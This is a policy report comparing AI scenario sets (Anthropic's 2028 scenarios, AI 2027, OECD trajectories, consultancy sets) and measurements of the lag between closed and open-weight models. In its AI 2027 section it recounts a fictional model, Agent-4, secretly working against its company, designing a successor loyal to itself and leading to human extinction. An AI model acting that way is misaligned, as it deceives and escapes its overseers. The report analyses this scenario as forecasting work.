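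If China could catch up anyway, tighter controls would still reduce American chipmakers' sales and might add to tension with Beijing, while giving the United States little or no lead. The United States would be better off putting more money into cyber defences and into selling its systems abroad, which is roughly what Sullivan and Feldman advise where copying is easy. An official unsure whether China can catch up could look for measures that help either way, such as better protection against the theft of model weights, and decide how many lost sales and how much tension to accept for controls that help only if it cannot.

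Scenarios that present diffusion as a result are still useful because they contain a causal claim that others can check. Anthropic says which actions would produce a 12-to-24-month lead, so its claim will look weak if the United States closes the loopholes and Chinese models remain six months behind. Such scenarios can also persuade people that a choice is urgent, which a set of neutral conditions may not do.

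When scenarios treat diffusion as a given condition, a government may overlook what it could do to make copying harder. Such scenarios also can't show which measures would work, because they begin after diffusion has already been made easy or hard. To compare better chip enforcement with action against distillation, an official would need scenarios in which the US takes one of these steps without the other. Anthropic's favourable scenario includes both, along with faster adoption, so readers can't tell how much each contributes to the lead.

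Whether diffusion is a condition or a result also depends on who is planning. A British hospital has no influence over American export controls, so for it both of Anthropic's scenarios are conditions it might face. In the favourable one, Chinese firms sell to few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the hospital would probably choose among American suppliers. In the unfavourable one, it could also consider cheaper Chinese models, including some it could run on its own premises. The hospital can use the two scenarios to compare a long contract with a short one, even though Washington can't use them to find out whether the controls will work. The hospital shouldn't count on the Chinese models being free to download, though, because Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best ones closed.

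## AI 2027 and the OECD trajectories: diffusion as a background assumption

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in how far the United States leads China. AI 2027, a detailed story that five writers published in April 2025, also features a US–China race and has two endings. But both endings branch from the same storyline, at a point where the Chinese competitor is two months behind. The US lead is a background assumption, so comparing the endings can't show how much it matters.

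AI 2027's writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind the 2021 timeline "What 2026 looks like", and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They were trying to predict events, not to give planners a set of alternatives. At publication they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. A best guess needs only one assumption about diffusion, but this becomes a problem when people use the story to choose policies. Its readers include US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

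### How capability spreads in the story

In AI 2027, a fictional US company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. Other US companies are three to nine months behind, and a fictional company called DeepCent represents China's leading developer.

In AI 2027, the public gets new AI mainly when OpenBrain decides to sell it. In early 2026 several competing models, one of them open-weight, match an older OpenBrain model called Agent-0, and the company responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in the year it releases a version that costs a tenth as much. OpenBrain then keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself. In July 2027, when its US rivals approach the level it had reached in January, it responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3.

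*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates how much of its computing power the leading company would use to serve outside customers. The share falls from about a third in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. Total computing power grows so fast that the amount serving customers still rises, from the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips to two million. People outside the company therefore use more and more AI while falling further behind what its own researchers have.

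America's allies also fall behind. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government doesn't learn about the models OpenBrain uses internally. This happens before the story's endings split, so a British official could conclude that such agreements should cover internal use, whichever ending seems likelier.

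In AI 2027, China catches up in two ways. From mid-2026, its government makes AI companies share research and then computing power, and concentrates new chips at one site. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2. Russia also tries to steal them but fails.

### Two endings with the same starting conditions

By autumn 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the company's safety team finds signs that the model is working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build models they can understand better, and a small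 group of people stays in control.

The theft, the pooled Chinese chips and the two-month lag all come before the vote. Both endings share them, so diffusion can't explain why only one is a catastrophe. The two endings are a well-designed test of whether to stop using a model that may be misaligned, because they start with so much else equal.

Control of computing power later changes in AI 2027's slowdown ending. The US president uses emergency production powers to close the AI projects of the five next-largest US developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent catches up by December 2027 because OpenBrain has gone back to a less capable model, but OpenBrain then regains a small lead because it has five times as much computing power. In the race ending, the US companies stay separate and DeepCent falls three months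 behind.

AI 2027 doesn't separate the effect of merging the US projects from the effect of caution. The projects merge in the slowdown ending, where the committee also heeds the warning, and no ending has one without the other. A reader could still easily conclude that the merger helps keep AI under control. AI 2027 also says it doesn't recommend everything in the slowdown ending. A US official considering such a merger would need at least one more ending to learn anything about its effects.

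### The numbers that drive the plot

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) rates how well each side protects its model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. At each level, a developer has a 95% chance of resisting a certain class of attacker for two months. Level 2 is enough against professional hackers looking for easy targets, level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 against ordinary operations by state agencies, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The table combines these ratings with the figures for computing power and lag.

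| Assumption | 2024–25 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company's share of world computing power | About 5% at the end of 2024 | About 14% | 18–20% |
| China's total share | About 14% | About 12% | 10–13% |
| Share that China devotes to building AGI | 2–3% | Rising as companies pool chips | About 12% |
| China's lag | About six months | About six months | Two months, then three in the race ending |
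| US weight security | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4, then 5 around the end of the year |
| Chinese weight security | Low, since its best models are open | Level 3 | Level 5 a few months before the US |

DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain has the strongest effect on the plot. The main argument against stopping Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead by December, about two months after the vote. A six-month lead would probably have survived, and the committee could have stopped Agent-4 without taking computing power from other companies.

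The date of the security upgrade matters for the same reason. China's theft succeeds because OpenBrain is still at security level 3 when it has a model worth stealing. If OpenBrain had reached level 4 a few months earlier, the theft might have failed and China's lag might have stayed closer to six months. The lag would still have shrunk somewhat, because research ideas are much harder to protect than weights, and in the scenario a spy passes those ideas to Beijing until August 2027.

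China's total share of computing power could be somewhat higher without much effect on the plot, because OpenBrain would still have enough of an advantage. The share is 10% in the story in August 2027 and about 13% in the computing supplement at the end of that year, with about 12% going to AGI. Using 12% instead of 10% would cut OpenBrain's advantage from 2:1 to about 1.7:1 before the merger, and from 5:1 to about 4:1 after it (this report's calculations).

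Pooling China's chips matters much more than the total. Dean expects China's four largest owners of AI chips to hold about 8% of the world's supply in 2027. If the four had equal shares and worked separately, OpenBrain would have about ten times as much computing power as each of them. So China becomes a close follower partly by concentrating control of chips at home.

China steals only one model in AI 2027, though the writers have since said that whether it would also steal a later one was close to a toss-up. They chose a single theft because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another one harder and slower, and because China was already so close behind that it had little to gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a second theft would take more than three months, and US intelligence expects advance warning of any bigger operation. China lags by only two months, so it would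 probably match the model before it finished stealing it.

This reasoning works in the race ending but is weaker in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which speeds up its research 70-fold, with a safer model that speeds it up only 20-fold. If China had a stolen copy of Agent-4, it would be well ahead. Anyone using the scenario to plan a pause should therefore add a version with a second theft.

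### The dispute over open models

The open-weight model of early 2026 has no effect on later events. If the writers had deleted it, nothing else in the story would need to change. In the slowdown ending, open source comes up once more, as something activists talk about. One critic called this neglect untenable. (He also said that the story doesn't mention open models at all, which is a small mistake.)

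He argued that strong open-weight models already existed in 2025 and several companies were committed to releasing more, so a scenario in which they stop mattering should explain why. He estimated that these models were about a year behind the leading ones and thought the gap was shrinking. Nobody can recall weights after release or make every user keep the safeguards, and the users would include criminals and hostile states. He concluded that anyone frightened by OpenBrain having a model in 2027 should also be frightened by everyone having an equally capable one in 2028.

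The story gives him some support. An outside evaluator finds that Agent-3-mini, after further training, can guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon. The government thinks terrorists who obtained its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The public is safe because the model stays on OpenBrain's servers and resists attempts to get round its safeguards. With a one-year lag, an open-weight model of similar ability would come out around July 2028, but neither ending includes one.

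Kokotajlo replied that he thought open-weight models wouldn't be good enough to make a dangerous virus on their own before 2028, and that few groups wanted to make one. He accepted that a small developer might release something as capable as OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, though he thought this far from certain. By then, he thought, superintelligent systems working for governments would probably find the terrorists or limit the damage. He also argued that models a year behind would not decide events during an explosive period of AI progress. He added that space had been limited and that he wasn't confident about all of this.

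The claim that few groups want such a weapon is plausible for viruses but not for cybercrime, which is profitable. The claim about superintelligent protection is harder to judge because it depends on timing. In AI 2027, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027. The table shows when an equally capable open-weight model would appear relative to the arrival of superintelligence, using both the one-year lag from the dispute and Epoch AI's recent average lag of four months. The calculation is this report's own.

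| Pace of progress | Time from top programmer to superintelligence | Open-weight version with a 12-month lag | Open-weight version with a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | 9 months | 3 months after superintelligence | 5 months before |
| Slowdown ending | 13 months | 1 month before | 9 months before |
| Five times slower than the race ending | 45 months | 33 months before | 41 months before |

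Kokotajlo's reply is strongest in the race ending with a one-year lag, where superintelligence can guard against misuse before strong open-weight models arrive. But AI 2027 also treats progress up to five times slower as plausible. At that pace, strong open-weight models would exist for years before any superintelligence could guard against their misuse. In the slowdown ending, it is less clear that the protection would arrive first, which supports the critic's view that open models become more dangerous if the frontier slows down.

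The four-month column probably makes the lag look too short, because Epoch AI compares released models, while OpenBrain keeps its best ones secret. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise think the true gap between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's comparable o1 was wider than the month between their releases, because OpenAI had presumably had something as good as R1 for several months. But adding six months of secrecy to a four-month lag gives ten months, which is shorter than the 13 months in the slowdown ending.

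Planners can make many decisions without settling the dispute. If the US government is deciding how to stop one company from losing control of the first superintelligence, Kokotajlo's premise matters most, and models a year behind may well be a distraction. The critic's premise is more useful to a health department deciding whether to stockpile protective equipment, or a hospital deciding how much to spend on cyber defence. Both need to know what attackers can download and when, and both have to act before any superintelligent protection exists.

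The two premises conflict directly on the decision to pause. If the leading companies stop and open-weight developers don't, the lag between them shrinks. An official who relies on AI 2027 will plan mainly for China catching up, as it does in the slowdown ending, and may not notice that everyone else could too.

### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The story's national shares of computing power have held up fairly well. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market note drawing on Epoch AI's estimates for 2025–26, puts the United States at 75% of AI computing power and China at 15%, close to the story's 70% and 12%. Dean expected the leading company to use around 10 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025.

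*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an early criticism, objected that the computing supplement's section on chip production almost entirely ignored China. The objection is fair for that section, but the supplement covers Chinese chips where it divides up the world's supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected about two million Huawei chips in the year to mid-2026, which would provide roughly half of China's new computing power.

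The six-month Chinese lag for 2026 also looks about right, since it matches Jake Sullivan's October estimate. But Moonshot and Z.ai have continued to publish separate models, which doesn't look much like the scenario's single national project. The critic's expectation that companies would keep releasing strong open-weight models has proved correct, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has shown that the danger they pose to cyber security is no longer hypothetical. State of AI, a website that follows the industry, now argues that it is more useful to ask whose open models the rest of the world will build on than to compare open models with closed ones. A hospital can't explore that question with AI 2027, because OpenBrain's products outclass everything else on sale in the scenario.

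The biggest omission may be distillation, in which rivals copy a model through paid access to it. Anthropic says this has helped Chinese companies keep up. Distillation requires no stolen weights, so a developer at security level 5 could still lose much of its advantage to its own customers. OpenBrain is partly protected because it doesn't sell Agent-2 or the full Agent-3. Releasing Agent-3-mini would give rivals plenty to copy, yet in the story it doesn't help them catch up. A company worried about distillation has to choose between selling its best model and keeping its lead, and neither ending shows what the company gives up by choosing.

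AI 2027 also overestimated how much computing power a frontier model would need. In the story, Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, at least 40 times as many as most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took. A lower computing requirement weakens the story's main barrier to diffusion, although a shortage of chips would still slow a follower's research.

The writers have also revised their views, mostly about speed. In July 2025 they moved their median date for automated coding back by about a year and a half. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, reported that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could automate coding, but he cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

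A later date doesn't by itself strengthen the critic's case. If superintelligence came in 2030 after the same nine-month sprint, open-weight models would have no more time to catch up during the sprint, but they would have more time to become dangerous before it began. In that earlier period, governments would have to deal with dangerous models without superintelligent help.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a new scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries, and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a decade in which the power of the technology spreads widely. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government instead merges the leading projects,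 a step the writers were not recommending. *AI 2040* thus treats diffusion as a policy that governments choose, whereas *AI 2027* treated it as a background assumption.

### The OECD trajectories

A scenario set can also treat diffusion as background by leaving it out. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four paths that differ in how capable AI becomes: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The capability levels are defined with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial scale for comparing AI with human abilities. The paths don't differ in who owns the best systems or who else can get them.

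All four OECD trajectories are plausible, according to the paper. They range from a plateau near the level AI had reached when the paper was written to AI that broadly surpasses humans, the newspaper The Northlines reports. AI has improved considerably since the paper came out in February 2026, so a plateau would now be at a higher level.

The OECD presents *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* as a baseline for studying future developments and their effects, and the omission has advantages for that purpose. Because openness isn't part of the four paths, they don't confound it with slow progress, as the 2026 British scenarios do. Governments that disagree about open models can still use the same paths, and can check fairly easily which path they are on because they need to measure only capability. The OECD's members also have very different access to AI, so a set that assumed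 British or American access would suit some of them poorly.

The paths can't guide a decision that depends on access until someone adds an assumption about it. Most readers will probably do this without noticing, by imagining that today's suppliers and prices stay as they are. It would be safer to write two versions of each of the four paths, one where a few sellers control the best systems and one where open-weight models stay close behind, making eight scenarios in matched pairs. The table shows two of these pairs for the hospital choosing its software, an example made up for this report.

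| OECD path | A few sellers control the best systems | Open-weight models stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Products hardly improve, so the hospital can sign a long contract if it gets a good price. | A downloaded model stays nearly as good as anything on sale, so running one in-house looks attractive. |
| Progress Accelerates | Losing access would be costly, so the hospital needs a guarantee of new versions and a right to leave. | Downloaded models soon become outdated and attackers have strong ones too, so the hospital needs frequent upgrades and better defences. |

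The hospital's best choice depends on both the column and the row. With only the OECD's four paths, it would know roughly how good AI might be in 2030, but not whether to rent it or run it itself. A ministry deciding how quickly to retrain workers may need less detail about ownership, so it could start with the paths as they are and add its own assumptions about adoption.

An omission is also harder to correct than a stated assumption. Dean gave dates and percentages, so readers can see that the computing shares were about right and that the security levels don't cover copying through paid access. They can also change one number and work out what follows. The OECD paths contain no comparable figure for diffusion to check against events, so a ministry using them should write down the lag and suppliers it assumes and set a date for checking them.

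## Diffusion as a number: time lags and expert scales

A ministry that records its assumed lag needs a figure it can check later. Several organisations publish lag estimates, but those for one open-weight model released in April 2026 range from two to eight months. Most of that spread comes from differences in method, so a planner should check the testers' methods before using their estimate in a scenario.

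### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure the lag between closed and open models is to choose a capability level and count the time between the dates when the first model of each kind reached it. For example, GPT-5 reached a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on August 7, 2025. On Epoch AI's scores, the first open-weight model to pass 150 was Kimi K2.6, on April 20, 2026, so the lag at that level was about eight and a half months.

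The eight and a half months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 is much longer than the five months between Gemini 3 Pro and the same Kimi model. Closed models reached 150 in August but moved clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6's score of 152 only in November, with Gemini 3 Pro. The longer lag is the time open models took to reach GPT-5's level, while the shorter one is how far back Kimi K2.6 would have been level with the frontier.

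In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it compared the best open-weight model so far with earlier closed models, to find the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled test results, and treated the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. This rule favors open models. It gives an average lag of four months, which rises to six if the open model must have the higher score outright.

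The Government Office for Science's figure of around three months matches an earlier Epoch AI estimate, published in October 2025, of 3.5 months for the period from January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, since four is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI changed its method in between.

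### One model, five lags

DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, and two government bodies tested it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in five fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only its cyber capability and reported the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek also gave its own estimate in a technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank.

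| Basis of the estimate | Closed models that V4 Pro roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Test results that DeepSeek selected, as CAISI interprets them | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, long attack on a simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
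| CAISI, nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro and the much stronger GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of one set of competition mathematics problems, so anyone who used only that test would find no lag. Both models came too close to a perfect score for the test to show how far apart they are. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

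CAISI also keeps PortBench private, so developers can't tune their models to it. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that its own estimate may therefore understate the gap. DeepSeek had an incentive to report the tests on which V4 Pro looked good, whereas CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance. I trust the longer figure more, at least for work that differs from the usual public tests.

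The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI's 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. Its simulated company network has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The two results give AISI's headline range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

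Testers disagree on whether open models are further behind in cyber capability than in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model level with a closed model from six months earlier overall, and with one from four months earlier on cyber. Epoch AI instead puts the lag at four months in general and six to seven on cyber, although its cyber figure is for the newer GLM-5.3. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber capability in April 2026. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would follow.

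A lag can be measured only once an open model has caught up, so the averages leave out capabilities that open models still lack. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In July, the lag for that ability was still growing, and its final length was unknown. Abilities like this one are the most worrying for a hospital's security team, but an average of past lags is only a rough guide to when attackers will be able to download them.

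### Turning months into a gap in capability

The lag shows how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. To find out how much worse the follower is, a planner also needs the pace of progress:

gap in capability = rate of progress × lag

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a three-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An eighteen-month lag is a gap of 21 points, roughly the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table also covers progress at half and three times that rate.

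| Lag | Gap at 7 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 42 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 7 | 21 |
| 18 months | 10.5 | 21 | 63 |

If the pace of progress tripled, a six-month lag would produce the same 21-point gap as an 18-month lag does now. A scenario author who shortens the lag to make a fast world look open may therefore still leave the follower just as far behind.

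With Epoch AI's figures of a four-month lag and 14 points of progress a year, the formula gives a gap of 4.7 points, but Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The mismatch comes largely from the generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, which shortens the lag but doesn't change the measured gap. The stricter rule's six-month lag gives 7 points, which is within the interval, so it is the better starting point for the formula.

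The formula also assumes steady progress, but the frontier often moves in jumps. When a company releases a much better closed model, the gap in points widens that day, while the lag in months grows by only one day per day. A department that tracks only the lag would be slow to notice a jump like the one in April.

The hospital could use both measures. To choose between renting a closed model and running an open one, it needs to know how much worse the open one would be at its own work. CAISI's scale helps because it converts into odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, which means it has about 14 times the odds of completing a given task. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time (this report's calculation). For its cyber defences, the hospital needs the lag, which AISI describes as the time defenders have to prepare before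 attackers can get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

### Who is behind

Scenario sets use "lag" for the delay of several followers, so the figures are not interchangeable. For instance, the British figures for open-weight models and for the public can't both go into the table above.

The same problem affects current estimates. CAISI's estimate of eight months is how far Chinese models trail American ones, while Epoch AI's estimate of four months is how far open models trail closed ones. The two are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Anthropic says they have begun to do, the lag for open models could grow while China's lag stayed the same. A hospital running open models would then have software that was falling behind, even though a defence ministry tracking China's progress would see no change.

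Even among people who can download a model, the lag depends on their equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. This is the better figure for a small clinic or a lone criminal with one good computer. For allies and the public, the lag depends on what companies and governments decide to release, so past averages are a poor guide.

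### Experts on a 100-point scale

The Council on Foreign Relations asked people what they expected for 2035, because nobody can measure that year's lag yet. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents set a slider between 0, where two or three actors can build frontier AI, and 100, where dozens can do so independently.

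The answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale. Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. An average would probably fall near the middle, where few respondents expect the world to be. Adding a margin of error wouldn't help much, because readers would still take the middle as the most likely outcome. Scenario authors would represent these answers better with one concentrated world and one diffuse world than with a single moderate one.

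Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether larger training runs will keep yielding gains, or about what diffusion means. The second explanation has some support, since more than 65% said that a major open-source frontier release would push towards diffusion, even though the slider measures who can build frontier AI, not who can download it.

The respondents were members of the Council and of a network of foreign policy institutes that it leads. Of those who gave details, 84% were based in North America, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 41% were 65 or older. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of the oldest group. Without the oldest group, about 57% expected concentration (this report's calculation), so the overall majority for diffusion depends on the respondents' age mix.

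With the hospital's invented payoffs, the contract for foreign models has a higher expected payoff than building on open-weight models if the closed world is more than about 44% likely. If the hospital treated the share of experts expecting concentration as that probability, it would barely favour the contract using the full sample's 46%, clearly favour it using the under-65s' share, and favour open models using the oldest group's. The short contract with flexible software, option C, has the highest expected payoff whenever the probability is between 20% and 75%, so it would be the best choice whichever group's share the hospital used. A share of experts isn't really a probability, and the survey concerns builders in 2035, not hospital software in 2031. But the example shows why a planner should consider both clusters, since a hedge is attractive because either extreme might happen, and a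 single middle estimate hides that.

Respondents also said which events would change their estimates. More than 60% thought that the nationalisation of a frontier lab, or a serious accident affecting national security or public safety, would lead to concentration. For a conflict between the United States and China the figure was 53%, and for a binding treaty it was 43%, perhaps because respondents pictured something like nuclear arms control. More than 65% named a shared computing effort by countries in the Global South as a push towards diffusion, besides an open-source frontier release. If there were large protests, 22% expected concentration, 25% expected diffusion and most of the rest expected little effect. A planner could use these events as signals to review a plan, although the answers give little idea of how far each event would move the outcome.

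### What a number adds and what it leaves out

A number is easier to monitor than a verbal axis. Officials can disagree for years about whether the world has moved from a 3 to a 4 on the British scale, but they can look up whether open models are still within six months of closed ones. They can also agree in advance how to respond if the figure changes. The hospital, for example, might plan to review its contract once open models come within three months of the frontier on tests that resemble its own work.

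Such a trigger works only if the method stays fixed. Epoch AI's two rules for catching up give answers two months apart for the same models, which is more than the difference between its 2025 and 2026 estimates. A planner who reacts to a one-month change could easily be reacting to noise or to a new way of counting. A scenario that gives a lag of "four months" rather than "slightly behind" should specify the models, tests and rule behind the figure, and preferably give a range.

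A lag also leaves out price, which the British axis includes. At list prices, AISI's network attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. Open models aren't always cheaper, though. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

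A time lag also leaves out the hardware and permission needed to run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, so running the model requires a cluster of specialised processors. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released it under a custom licence, which a hospital's lawyers would have to read before anyone installed the model. A hospital that can't afford the machines has to rent the model from a company that can, so it still depends on a supplier, however short the lag is.

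## Consultancy scenarios: adoption in the place of ownership

Consultancies' scenarios for businesses focus mostly on how much those businesses use AI and how well they use it, even though a business that rents AI depends on a supplier just as a hospital does. The British government's scenario set scores adoption separately from access, but the consultancy sets often consider only adoption when they describe how AI spreads.

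*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), from McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates what automation could be worth in the United States by 2030. PwC's *Value in motion* documents a model of world growth with three scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a two-by-two grid, as do two Deloitte scenario sets, one from 2026 on AI agents and an older one on generative AI. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from Germany's appliedAI Institute, is a useful comparison from outside the consultancies.

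| Set | What varies | Values | Horizon | Who owns the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | Share of US work hours automated | Early, midpoint or late adoption | 2030 | Absent from the calculation |
| PwC | Productivity gain from adopting AI; new tasks per ten automated; climate factors | 33%, 17% or 1%; 12, 10 or 8 | 2035 | Absent from the inputs |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress; workforce readiness | Exponential or incremental; widespread or limited | 2030 | In the stories, not on the axes |
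| Deloitte, AI agents | How firms treat agents; who gains | As labour or infrastructure; many or few | 2030 | Partly implied by who gains |
| Deloitte, generative AI | Growth for society; firms' results from AI | Shared or unequal; good or poor | End of 2027 | Passing mentions |
| appliedAI Institute | Speed of AI progress | Plateau, continued or accelerated | 36 months | Only in the recommended measures |

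### Ownership as part of the story

Two of the World Economic Forum's scenarios have the same exponential progress in AI but very different markets for it. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps costs low and AI agents spread widely. In The Age of Displacement, a handful of "state-like companies" control the leading models, the computing power and the data, and they determine what automation costs and who gets access.

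These two worlds are nearly a matched pair, though perhaps by accident, because they are separated by how well workers have prepared for AI. A firm that expects to do worse in the second world can't tell whether the cause is its staff's skills or its supplier's power. The set also has no world that combines well-trained workers with a few powerful sellers. A firm that has spent heavily on training its staff to use AI has particular reason to worry about that combination, since more of its work will run on rented models.

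The World Economic Forum advises firms to diversify their AI tools and providers in only one scenario, The Age of Displacement, and doesn't include this advice in its nine "no-regret" strategies for every scenario. Leaving it out makes sense if firms can easily change supplier in the other three scenarios, but the two slower ones contain too little about suppliers for a reader to check this.

Deloitte comes closest to putting ownership on an axis. It asks whether the gains from AI agents will spread broadly or go mainly to early adopters and hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies. This is an outcome, like the balance of power in RAND's scenarios, and it groups sellers with their customers. When a hyperscaler charges more for its agents, it gains at the expense of the early adopters that rent them. Yet both groups win in The First-Mover Future, where hyperscalers build wide "moats"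 around their models and early adopters push out their competitors. An insurer could conclude from this scenario that it should move early, but it couldn't tell how much of the profit it would keep after paying its supplier.

The older Deloitte set mentions suppliers more often. In one world, hyperscalers and chip companies gain the most, and vendor lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a supplier) may get worse. In another, where AI disappoints, firms can save money by using small models built for particular jobs. Readers can't test the effect of either supplier market, because the set's axes are whether growth is shared and whether AI improves firms' results.

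The appliedAI Institute's three projections differ only in how fast AI improves. The institute gives a plateau a 5% chance, continued progress 50% and faster progress 45%. It leaves ownership out of the projections, along with adoption, which it treats as a consequence of that progress. Dependence on foreign suppliers comes up only among its recommended measures, one of which is to expand European computing capacity to reduce that dependence. The institute ties this measure to the two faster projections, which seems odd because Europe could depend just as heavily on foreign providers if AI stopped improving.

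### From work hours to $2.9 trillion

Yee and colleagues use a simple calculation for each occupation, then add up the results:

value = number of workers × average wage × share of hours automated

They estimate that existing technology, including some that developers have shown only in laboratories, could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. For 2030 they assume 27%, the midpoint between an early-adoption and a late-adoption scenario. At 2024 wages, this comes to $2.9 trillion a year, including $351 billion in healthcare and social assistance and $250 billion in manufacturing. The healthcare figure is higher, even though the adoption rate is only 20% there and 31% in manufacturing, because healthcare has a much larger wage bill.

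The $2.9 trillion is what employers pay for the hours that machines would take over. Yee and colleagues don't subtract running costs or investment, or count anything people might produce in the time they save. They also don't estimate the effect on GDP or employment. The figure is therefore not a forecast of profits or lost jobs.

With adoption at 27%, the total would be the same whether employers rented closed models from two companies or ran open ones themselves, but the money would be divided differently. Software agents account for 77% of the total, or about $2.3 trillion. If employers paid 10% of that to the owners of the models, the fees would be about $230 billion a year. If a few powerful sellers could charge 40%, the fees would be about $900 billion. (The 10% and 40% rates are invented for this report.) Firms that ran open models would still pay for machines and engineers, but nobody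 could raise the price of a model they had already downloaded.

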